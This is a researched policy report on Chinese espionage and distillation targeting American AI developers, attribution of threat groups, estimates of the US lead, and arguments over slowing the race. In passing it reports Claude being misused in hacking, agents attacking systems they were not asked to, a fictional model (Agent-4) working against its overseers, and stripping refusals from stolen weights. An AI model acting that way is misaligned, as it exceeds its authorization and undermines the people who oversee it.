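# Chinese cyber-espionage against American AI development and the US-China contest over AI

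## Background: what can be stolen from AI developers, and how theft is traced to a state

American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build most of the world's frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Chinese companies build the closest rivals. American officials have for years accused the Chinese government of taking American technology through espionage. American officials and security companies say hackers with ties to China have tried to break into the computers and accounts of AI researchers and, since 2025, of people who advise on American AI policy. They also accuse Chinese AI companies of copying American models by sending them questions in bulk and training on the answers. The Chinese government denies conducting any cyber-espionage.

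How much China gains depends on what the hackers or copiers get. Most of what an AI developer owns is of limited use by itself.

### What an AI developer holds

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They fit in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training or being monitored by its developer. A thief could also train the model further, for instance to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. But the file doesn't include the method used to train the model, so a rival who steals it still has to learn how to build the next one, and newer models will overtake the stolen copy. A rival short of chips can run the copy only for a few users.

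Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a developer train a better model with the same computing power. They carry over from one model to the next, so they can stay useful after a given set of weights is obsolete. They are also small enough for an engineer to memorize and take out of the building. But a rival needs chips to train on and people who can make the method work to benefit from it, and the advantage disappears once someone else publishes or rediscovers it.

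Training data is harder to price because a rival can collect much of it from the public internet. The data worth stealing is expensive or slow to produce. In *Taking a Bigger Byte*, testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Lin (2026) listed source code, labeled data, specialist text collections, sets of test questions and operational records. Lin, who runs the company Twenty Technologies, also argued that such data matters well beyond frontier models because it speeds up applied AI in factories, logistics and weapons.

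Some developers, including Google, also design their own chips. A chip design is nearly useless without a factory that can make the chip, and few factories can make the most advanced ones.

Spies can also steal a company's plans, such as what it will release and when, which chips it will buy, and what it will ask of the government. Plans differ from the other items on the list because a thief needs no chips or engineers to use them, but must get them in time. Governments have plans too, and the officials, scholars and advisers who shape them keep drafts and opinions in their email. Policy espionage is spying on these people to learn what a government will do, rather than how a technology works.

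### Four routes

Hacking means entering a computer or an account without permission, and in principle it can give an attacker access to anything on the list. It often begins with credential phishing, in which the attacker tricks someone into revealing a login.

An insider can steal secrets without breaking in. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google software engineer with taking the company's AI trade secrets and passing them to two companies in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. An insider can also explain the stolen files, which matters a good deal for algorithmic secrets.

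Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. According to Axios, distilling a competitor's model involves querying a model such as Claude or Gemini millions of times through its API (the connection by which other programs use it) and building a dataset from the replies. The copier gets an imitation of the model's behavior but not its weights, and learns only as much about its training methods as the replies reveal. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused actors based mostly in China of doing this through proxy accounts that hide who is asking.

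The last route is open publication. Researchers publish papers, and some companies release their models' weights for anyone to download. This involves no theft, but it complicates claims of theft elsewhere. When a Chinese model uses a method that an American laboratory also uses, the Chinese developers may have stolen it, read about it or worked it out themselves, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the finished model.

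A state can also collect what it wants in other ways. Lin pointed to data brokers, research partnerships and cloud services, and warned against treating the whole problem as hacking.

### How analysts attribute an intrusion

Attribution is a judgment, made with a stated level of confidence, about who carried out an intrusion and for whom. Analysts base it on the hackers' malicious software, servers, web addresses and choice of targets, and sometimes on the language they work in. When several intrusions share enough of these features, analysts treat them as the work of one team, called a threat group, and give it a label.

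Each kind of trace has its own weakness. Software can be weak evidence because hackers share, sell and copy it. Mascellino (2026) reported in *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* that the group the security company Proofpoint labels TA419 targeted American AI policy experts in 2026 with a fake login page built from an open-source kit, which anyone can download. The module that TA419 added to follow each victim through the login is probably better evidence, because fewer people have it. Servers and addresses are useful when a group reuses them, but much less so when it hides its traffic among Google's or Cloudflare's. The choice of targets indicates who would want the information, but usually more than one government would.

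Language is the weakest clue to which state is behind a theft. In May 2024, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024), Proofpoint described a "Chinese-speaking" group that had sent malicious email to fewer than ten people tied to one leading American AI organization. That description doesn't establish where the hackers were or who employed them.

Proofpoint's *Going Underground* illustrates how several kinds of evidence are combined to attribute an attack. In July and August 2025, someone impersonating John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, emailed American specialists in trade and economic policy. Proofpoint attributed the emails "with high confidence" to a group it calls TA415. It cited several independent overlaps with infrastructure the group was known to use, methods that matched the group's,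 and targets in line with Chinese state interests.

That confidence concerns whether TA415 sent the emails, not whether it works for the Chinese state. For the second question, Proofpoint relied on American indictments, which identify the group as a contractor in Chengdu. Security companies had tracked the group for years before prosecutors announced charges in 2020, but they had not proved whom it worked for, partly because some of its victims made no sense as targets of an intelligence service, according to The China Project's *DOJ sanctions 5 Chinese hackers operating with ‘tacit’ state support* (2020).

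### What the labels claim

Used carefully, "China-linked" is the weakest term and means only that some evidence connects the hackers to China. "China-aligned" adds that their activity serves the interests of the Chinese state, without specifying who pays them. "State-sponsored" means that the state directs, hires or pays them. No authority enforces these meanings, and three reports on the same emails use different terms. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), the first public report on TA419, uses "China-aligned." Mascellino uses "China-linked" in the headline and "China-aligned" in the first sentence, and the news report *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) uses only "Chinese hackers." Proofpoint also calls TA415 "China-aligned" in a title and "state-sponsored" a few paragraphs later. The adjective is therefore a poor guide to the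 strength of the evidence, and readers have to look for the evidence itself.

One hacking group can have several names, so counting names overstates the number of groups. SecurityWeek's *Details Emerge on Chinese Hacking Operation Impersonating US Lawmaker* gives six other names for TA415: APT41, Barium, Brass Typhoon, Bronze Atlas, Wicked Panda and Winnti. Each security company sees a different part of the hackers' activity through its own customers and defines the group from that part, which is why Proofpoint writes that TA415 "overlaps with" what others track. AI developers now name groups too. Anthropic (2026) explains that the company numbers the groups it catches as "GTGs," for Generative Threat Groups. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude against more than 30 organizations, an episode discussed in the Council on Foreign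 Relations' *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*.

Chinese officials reject attempts to trace cyber-espionage to their government. After the Moolenaar emails, the embassy in Washington called attribution unreliable and complained of "groundless accusations without solid proof," as quoted in SecureWorld's *China-Linked APT41 Targets U.S. Trade Policy Stakeholders in Cyber Espionage*. The general objection has some merit, because outsiders can't check most of the evidence, security companies sell protection against the threats they describe, and Proofpoint declined to name TA419's targets. But Reuters independently identified one of those targets, the former White House official Alex Engler, who confirmed that he had received an email. For some groups, the evidence also goes well beyond technical traces, because prosecutors have described the businesses behind them.

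### Hackers for hire

China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) handles civilian foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, its Ministry of Public Security (MPS) runs the police, and the People's Liberation Army collects intelligence for military purposes. According to a US Justice Department indictment, the MSS and MPS used "an extensive network of private companies and contractors" to break into computers abroad in a way that obscured their role.

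One such company was i-Soon, which prosecutors say carried out hacking from about 2016 to 2023. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals, including i-Soon employees and two MPS officers. The company worked with at least 43 MSS and MPS bureaus and charged $10,000 to $75,000 per hacked email inbox, according to department figures reported in Security Affairs' *The U.S. DoJ charges 12 Chinese nationals for state-linked cyber operations*. Prosecutors described the victims as religious organizations, journalists and government agencies, so the case is not evidence of theft from AI developers. It does show that Chinese agencies will pay for access to a single inbox, which is the kind of access credential phishing provides.

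Chengdu 404, the company behind TA415, advertised defensive security services to clients while its staff hacked, according to The China Project's report on the indictment. Chengdu 404 also did business with i-Soon. Some of the people charged reportedly claimed links to the MSS, but such claims are weaker evidence of a state link than a contract or payment record would be.

Contractors sometimes hack without orders from the state. Lin told the commission that operators in the 2025 cases hacked both at the state's direction and on their own initiative, then sold the results to several state customers. In an earlier case, described in the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*, two men allegedly worked with a provincial arm of the MSS while also hacking for personal profit. Even a correct finding that a contractor such as Chengdu 404 carried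 out an intrusion therefore doesn't establish whether an agency ordered it, the company hoped to find a buyer, or an employee was stealing on the side.

Analysts sometimes try to infer the contract from the hackers' behavior. *Tall Tales*, by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes hackers who seemed to seek only access to email accounts. It suggests, reasonably but tentatively, that this "may indicate a specific contract," with other teams doing the rest of the work.

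### Spying for the state and stealing for companies

The United States objects to a state stealing business secrets to help its companies compete, but not to espionage as such, since it spies too. This norm, in one form or another, was at least forty years old when Rascoff examined it in the *University of Chicago Law Review*. On September 16, 2015, President Obama told American executives that all states gather intelligence and that he expected China to go after American state secrets. But he called stealing trade secrets from companies "fundamentally different" and "an act of aggression that has to stop" (White House, 2015).

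Nine days later Obama and President Xi Jinping announced an understanding that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021) notes that no Chinese leader had accepted the American distinction before, and that the G20 countries adopted nearly the same words two months later. Neither president explained where that distinction lay, and they stated the promise differently. In the White House transcript, *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama limits it to theft "for commercial advantage," while Xi, in English translation, renounces online theft of intellectual property with no such limit.

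Chinese economic hacking did fall. The security company FireEye examined 182 compromises of American targets and reported in The Cipher Brief that active operations fell from about two dozen to a handful after the agreement. But they had already dropped from more than 60 in 2013 to just over 30 by early 2015, so the agreement doesn't explain the whole decline. Burke mentions another explanation, that Xi was already rooting out corruption in the army and moving its hackers toward quieter methods. Quieter hacking would also lower FireEye's count, which includes only what the company could detect.

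By 2018 observers disagreed about whether the promise still held. Segal, at the Council on Foreign Relations, saw evidence that Beijing had adapted its methods after the downturn. According to a 2018 analysis from the think tank CNAS, little activity blatantly broke the terms as written, and their ambiguity made violations hard to prove. The United States has since accused China of breaking the promise. Burke writes that China may never have meant to keep it, or that Xi may have regarded it as a personal bargain with Obama. Chinese leaders may also see the theft of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, as national security work that the promise never covered.

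The 2015 terms fit AI poorly. Both a chatbot company and an army could use the same weights, so a government that stole them could claim it did so for national security. Distillation through a purchased account may not count as "cyber-enabled theft", and the promise binds only governments, not companies that copy on their own initiative. The distinction Obama drew permits reading an adviser's email to learn what Washington will do about chips. The United States can try to stop such spying, but by its own standard it has little ground to call it illegitimate.

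### Main events since October 2022

- **October 2022:** The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.
- **2024:** The Justice Department indicts a former Google engineer over AI trade secrets.
- **May 2024:** Proofpoint reports phishing of people tied to a leading American AI organization by a Chinese-speaking group.
- **March 2025:** The Justice Department charges 12 Chinese nationals in the i-Soon and APT27 hacking cases.
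- **April 2025:** TA419 begins, at the latest, to phish think tanks, universities, law firms and defense contractors in the United States and Japan.
- **July–August 2025:** TA415 poses as Congressman Moolenaar to reach specialists in US-China trade.
- **November 2025:** Anthropic discloses that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude against more than 30 organizations.
- **Early 2026:** OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of large-scale distillation.
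- **February 2026:** TA419 poses as a senior Anthropic employee to approach a think-tank analyst.
- **April 23, 2026:** Kratsios sends federal agencies a memo alleging "industrial-scale" distillation by mostly China-based actors.
- **July 2026:** TA419 poses as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, to reach AI policy experts.
- **October 1, 2026:** Proofpoint's findings on TA419 become public.

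## The view that espionage threatens the American lead

Many American legislators and former officials think China could wipe out the American lead in AI by stealing what American companies have built. The lead is the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. The argument has four steps:

1. The country with the best AI gains military and economic power over its rivals.
2. The United States is only months ahead of China.
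3. Stealing research costs far less than doing it.
4. American developers that fail to guard their research are therefore paying for China's progress as well as their own.

People who believe espionage threatens the American lead made their case at length in April 2026 at a hearing of the House Select Committee on China, *China’s Campaign to Steal America’s AI Edge* (2026). One witness, Yusuf Mahmood, directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. In his testimony, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), Mahmood said that the hundreds of billions of dollars going into American AI are "likely actively fueling the CCP’s authoritarian and anti-American designs."

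### The case for each step

The House Select Committee on China treats the link between AI and power as settled. In the investigation summarized in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), it wrote that AI "sits at the center of U.S.-China competition" and that Beijing wants to control the technology to strengthen its military and withstand foreign pressure. Mahmood pointed to the Chinese military's search for AI that can detect American naval forces. He also said that Iran had attacked American troops with weapons powered by Chinese AI, but the article he cites is about Chinese firms marketing intelligence on American forces, which seems like a looser connection.

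Mahmood mostly assumes, rather than argues, that having the best model a few months early matters. That is much less certain than the importance of AI to armies, which few people doubt. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission the same month, Lin described a Chinese strategy of putting cheap AI into factories, robots and logistics and learning from the resulting data. If power comes mainly from that kind of use, a slightly older model in wide use could contribute more to it than the newest one.

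The claim that theft is cheap has better support. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, of stealing more than two thousand pages of the company's AI trade secrets. Ding had told a Chinese chat group about Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it." Mahmood argued that stolen methods could save Chinese developers years of research, since many American developers spend most of their computing power on experiments. He said that a thief who stole a model's weights could use its full abilities immediately without paying to train it. Former officials made a similar case to the House Intelligence Committee in July. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that a Chinese spy agency today would be "looking at frontier model companies," according to Defense One's *Spies are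 targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

Mahmood's evidence that developers are easy to steal from is more mixed. He noted that about 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, and that Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services. These facts indicate who might come under pressure but not how many have spied.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had made this argument before these hearings in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. The essays predicted that whoever first built AI far beyond human ability would gain decisive military advantages. Aschenbrenner thought American laboratories were leaving their secrets almost unguarded against China. He considered it more urgent to protect unpublished methods than model weights, because the weights most worth stealing did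 not exist yet.

Gladstone AI, a company that has advised the US government on AI risks, published *America's Superintelligence Project* in April 2025. Legis1, in a preview of a congressional hearing, relays the report's warning that the leading laboratories are "perilously vulnerable" to Chinese theft. Mahmood repeats the report's claims that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal the weights of frontier models, and that researchers at one developer joke that it should call itself "the leading Chinese AI lab." Both claims are secondhand accounts of what unnamed employees suspect. They are a reason to investigate, but they don't establish that any particular theft took place.

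### How long the lead is

Mahmood's figure of about seven months comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines the results of many tests into one score for each model and compares when American and Chinese models reached the same scores. From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government does its own measuring at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested by then, about eight months behind. The method comes from school testing. Each model *i* has an ability $\theta_i$, each task *j* has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the model solves the task with probability

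$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. It can then see which older American model had the same ability as the Chinese one, which in this case was GPT-5.

A lead that looks small in months can be a large gap in ability. CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. On its scale, that 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should solve it less than one time in ten.

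The result depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model matched American models that were only two months old on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on, so its figure deserves more trust.

Chinese developers have released better models since. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, rates the June model as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. By release date, that is a lag of six months overall, and the lag in hacking skill is about four months. Then Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, and it beat the leading American models in tests of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) called this a blow to policymakers who had taken comfort in a lead of six to 12 months.

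The headline was premature. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), estimated K3's score on Epoch's index from early results and put the model about four and a half to five and a half months behind the US frontier. On a different index, weighted toward short coding and agent tasks, K3 trailed by less than two months.

K3 was also well behind in hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, in 20 cases on average, while K3 did not gain it in any.

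Estimates in percent make the lead look even smaller. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent in March and called it "effectively closed." China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October. Such figures are a poor measure of the lead in time, because strong models get similar high scores on an easy test. In CAISI's results for May, DeepSeek V4 Pro was three percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test and 34 points behind on a software test that CAISI had kept private.

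All the estimates in months above measure how long ago an American model was as good as today's best Chinese one. The gap can also be measured by how long China will need to match today's best American model. scaling01 projected that China would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, around the turn of the year or, by another method, in March 2027. That is nine to 11 months after the launch. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gave a figure of up to nine months.

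Seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lead, though in retrospect it may be a little high for the newest Chinese models. All of these estimates exclude models that a company has finished but not released.

### What a theft does to a seven-month lead

Suppose the American lead is seven months and both countries advance at the same speed. If hackers working for China stole the weights of the best American model, and China had enough chips to run it, the lead would drop to zero that day.

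The American lead starts to grow back the day after a theft, because American developers keep improving their models while the stolen copy stays the same. After seven months the lead is seven months again, and the copy is worthless because China's own models are as good. China has had early use of a model that it would have matched anyway.

The theft has a lasting effect only if it speeds up China's own research. The stolen model might write code for Chinese engineers or generate training data. If it made their work a quarter faster, their own models would match it in 5.6 months instead of seven (7 ÷ 1.25). By then the Americans would be 5.6 months ahead of it. The stolen model would no longer speed up Chinese research after that, so the American lead would stay at 5.6 months.

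Stolen methods, by contrast, would bring China a lasting gain but not an immediate one. If Chinese engineers had the chips they needed and took three months to train a model with the stolen methods, the American lead would fall to three months and stay there. Without those chips, the lead would shrink by less or take longer to shrink.

| What China steals | Lead at once | After 3 months | After 7 months |
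|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Weights, once | 0 | 3 months | 7 months |
| Weights, once, with research a quarter faster | 0 | 3 months | 5.6 months |
| Methods, once | 7 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Weights, every three months | 0 | 0 | 1 month |

Repeated theft of weights is the worst case for the United States. If China stole the newest weights every three months, the American lead would stay between zero and three months, however weak China's own research was. But every theft would have to succeed, and being detected once could put an end to them. Theft alone could not put China ahead of the company it stole from, but it might briefly put China ahead of everyone else, because developers use their best models before they sell them. For example, scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch.

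The example also leaves out quantity. A country with more chips can run more copies of a model, and run them faster. Mahmood cites an Epoch estimate that all of China's AI computing power is about a fifth of what Google alone owns. A stolen model would let China match the quality of American AI for a while, but China could not run nearly as many copies.

### The Soviet bomb

People who make this argument often compare the AI contest to the Cold War. At the April hearing, Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race" (Bloomberg Law, *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China*, 2026). In 2024 the US-China commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI as capable as people. The original Manhattan Project is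 the obvious comparison because Soviet spies penetrated it.

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a near copy in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American design. In 1951 the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs and other spies had saved the Soviet program at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them. On those estimates, the American monopoly would have lasted between five and a half and seven years without espionage, instead of four.

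Part of the comparison is sound. Soviet engineers had the stolen design, but they still had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium. A shortage of uranium held them back, much as a shortage of chips would hold back anyone who stole AI methods. They also had the skill to improve on the stolen design, and in 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own. Chinese engineers surely have that skill too, since they already build models that are only months behind the best.

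But the 1945 bomb design could still destroy a city in 1955, whereas a model stolen today will be ordinary within a year. Stealing models also can't save China years, because a thief can't save more time than the lead itself, which is now a matter of months. The comparison still supports alarm only for those who believe, as Aschenbrenner did, that AI is near a threshold like the one in physics in 1945, where arriving a few months earlier changes the balance of power.

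### The weakest step

The argument is weakest in its last step, from poor security to Chinese progress. Critics can grant that theft costs little and still doubt that it has helped China much, since China has few chips for exploiting what it steals. Mahmood himself conceded that the gains from different kinds of theft "are difficult to quantify." He asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by the American spy agencies, partly for that reason.

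He did argue indirectly that Chinese models stay a few months behind so consistently that copying explains the pattern better than independent invention does. He was talking about distillation, but the reasoning would also apply to espionage. The argument isn't very persuasive. The lag has not been very consistent, ranging from four to 14 months, and a company that reads published papers and hires well would also trail the leaders by some months.

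Espionage is also only one of several ways China might benefit from American work. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list it alongside smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers and research help from American models. They say distillation deserves the most attention. According to Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*, even the April witnesses spent their time on "more obvious problems" than stolen models. The group campaigns on trade, so it has its own reasons to emphasize those problems.

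The best reply is that a shortage of chips makes stolen methods more valuable. A developer with few chips has little computing power to spare for failed experiments, so it gains the most from learning which ones worked. The reasoning is sound, but no public evidence shows that China has obtained such methods on a large scale. The papers Ding stole described how Google runs its AI data centers, which is useful knowledge but doesn't explain how to build a better model.

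A second reply is that espionage can do harm even if it brings only temporary parity. In the same government tests, K3 broke into a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven. With a stolen copy of either American model, Chinese hackers would gain that improvement at once, and they could do a lot of damage in the months before it went out of date. This would require stealing the model's weights, which is harder than stealing documents.

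### Proposed remedies

Holders of this view have proposed a long list of measures:

- **Security standards.** Mahmood wants Congress to let the Pentagon set minimum standards for every large AI developer. A 2026 defense law already tells the Pentagon to write a security framework, but it sets no deadline and covers only the Pentagon's own contractors.
- **Test attacks.** The National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic spying and defense, would try to break into the developers that agree to it and tell them what it found.
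- **Protection for whistleblowers.** Employees could report weak security to the government without losing their jobs.
- **Counterintelligence.** H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, told the July hearing that American efforts against Chinese spying had fallen far behind. The White House has ordered agencies to help protect AI, but has set up no dedicated program like the one it created for quantum research, Defense One reported.
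- **Action against distillation.** Mahmood suggested a task force that would include the NSA. CNAS (2026) notes that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill against the copying of American models in April.
- **Retaliation.** Lin would have American agencies disrupt Chinese hackers' servers continually, not just after major incidents, and would impose sanctions on the contractors who work for Chinese intelligence.
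- **Better information.** Besides the intelligence estimate, Mahmood proposed $50–100 million a year for CAISI, which has 20 to 30 full-time employees.
- **Tighter export controls.** The House Select Committee on China recommended four bills. They would seek matching restrictions from allies, require licenses for exports of advanced chips to countries of concern, tie export limits to what China can make itself, and let the government restrict Chinese access to American chips through cloud services.

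The committee named only those four bills when it announced its investigation, and none of them would require an AI company to protect its research.

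## The view that poor security is a reason to slow the race

Some people who take Chinese espionage just as seriously conclude that American developers should slow down. If China can steal the newest American model, it soon gains every American advance. Racing then makes both countries' AI more powerful without lengthening the American lead.

Suppose again that China steals the best American weights every three months. If American developers double their pace, the best model in Chinese hands also improves twice as fast, and the lead doesn't grow. The Americans pay for the extra speed, and everyone has less time to find out whether the new models are safe.

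Poor security by itself is a reason to improve security, not to slow down. A developer that could buy good security with money alone could protect its models and keep racing. The case for a slowdown also depends on security measures slowing development. That is plausible, since engineers work more slowly when they can't move files freely, discuss methods with other teams or connect their training computers to the internet. RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, also judged in 2024 that no AI developer could yet keep out the most capable states.

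### The stolen model in *AI 2027*

The best-known version of the argument is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors and focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind and short of chips. Chinese intelligence can steal OpenBrain's current model now, or wait for a better one and risk OpenBrain tightening its security first.

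In the scenario "AI 2027", China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, a model that can do much of a research engineer's work. The hackers use the login of an insider with administrator rights. The American president sends military and intelligence staff into OpenBrain and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. The cyberattacks do little damage because China has already moved much of its computing power to an isolated, guarded site.

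Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, writes in *Introducing AI 2027* that China "steals the weights of the leading American AI, and maintains near-parity." This near-parity matters more to the plot than anything China does with the stolen model. By October 2027, OpenBrain's researchers have evidence that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them, and a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to stop using it. DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, is two months behind. In one ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 for fear of losing the race, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down, and people keep control.

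*AI 2027* is a scenario, so it isn't evidence that such a theft will happen, and how much China gains from the theft is an assumption. DeepCent stays close partly because Agent-2 speeds up its own research. Otherwise the benefit of a single theft would fade. The happier ending also depends on the US government giving OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's total from a fifth to half. So even in this scenario, the United States can slow down after a theft without falling behind if it has enough chips.

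### How much slowing the lead allows

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the industry to slow down, but only as far as the American lead allows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computers they had not been asked to attack. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and speed limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

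Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world." Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, Chinese projects could pull ahead, run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and "militarily dominate democracies."

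On this view, a lead over China gives American developers time to make their models safe, and espionage can shorten that time. If stolen methods cut the lead from seven months to three, developers could delay their models by at most three months for safety work without falling behind.

Even without theft, a seven-month lead leaves little room for delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. One such wait fits easily within that lead, but three 90-day waits would erase it unless something slows China as well.

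Amodei's answer is to slow China by restricting chips. In his first essay, he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*) and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad. In his second, he backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. All three bills deal with chips or the machines that make them, and none would stop a spy from copying a file. Embedded evaluators would check a developer's safety practices, but they would also give foreign intelligence services more people to try to recruit.

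### A race between two teams

*AI 2027* and Amodei both assume that a close race makes developers careless. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave that idea a mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI:

- Chance gives each team a capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$. A larger $\mu$ means that capability counts for more, compared with cutting corners.
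- Each team chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1.
- The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so safety slows a team down.
- The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at $1 - e$. The number $e$, between 0 and 1, is the teams' enmity.

When two teams have $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. If neither knows its own capability or the other's, each gains by adding safety until the lower chance of winning outweighs the benefit of a safer win. This happens at $s = \mu / 2e$, or one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

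Now let both teams learn that their capabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. If the leader stays at a safety of one half, its score is 0.1, and the other team can win by choosing any safety below 0.4. It will do that, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader has to cut its own safety to stay in front, and the undercutting stops only when the trailing team can't win even with no safety at all. The leader then has a safety of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. In general, the leader chooses

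$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{c_1 - c_2}{e}\right)$$

where $c_1$ is its capability and $c_2$ is its rival's. Lower enmity allows more safety because the trailing team would sometimes rather lose to a careful rival than win carelessly.

In this model, theft narrows the gap between the teams. If the trailing team steals enough to raise its capability from 0.5 to 0.58, the leader's safety falls from 0.1 to 0.02. The thief still loses the race, but the chance of disaster rises from 90 to 98 percent. OpenBrain's committee ends up in roughly this situation.

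Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that information also raises the danger: teams that know more about one another's capabilities, and about their own, take more risks. The two-team case supports this only in part. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the chances of disaster are:

| What each team knows | Full enmity ($e = 1$) | Half enmity ($e = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% |
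| Its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

The race is safest when neither side knows its own strength or the other's, but governments and companies usually have some idea of their own. Spying tells them about the other side's strength too, which moves them from the second row of the table to the third. On average that move does not increase the danger, and when enmity is one half it reduces it.

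Knowing the rival's capability does raise the danger when the race is close. With full enmity, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that number. At capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the winner's safety level is therefore 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent, compared with 90 percent when both teams know each other's capabilities. At 0.9 and 0.1, that knowledge cuts the chance of disaster from 55 to 20 percent, because the leader can see that it has room to be careful.

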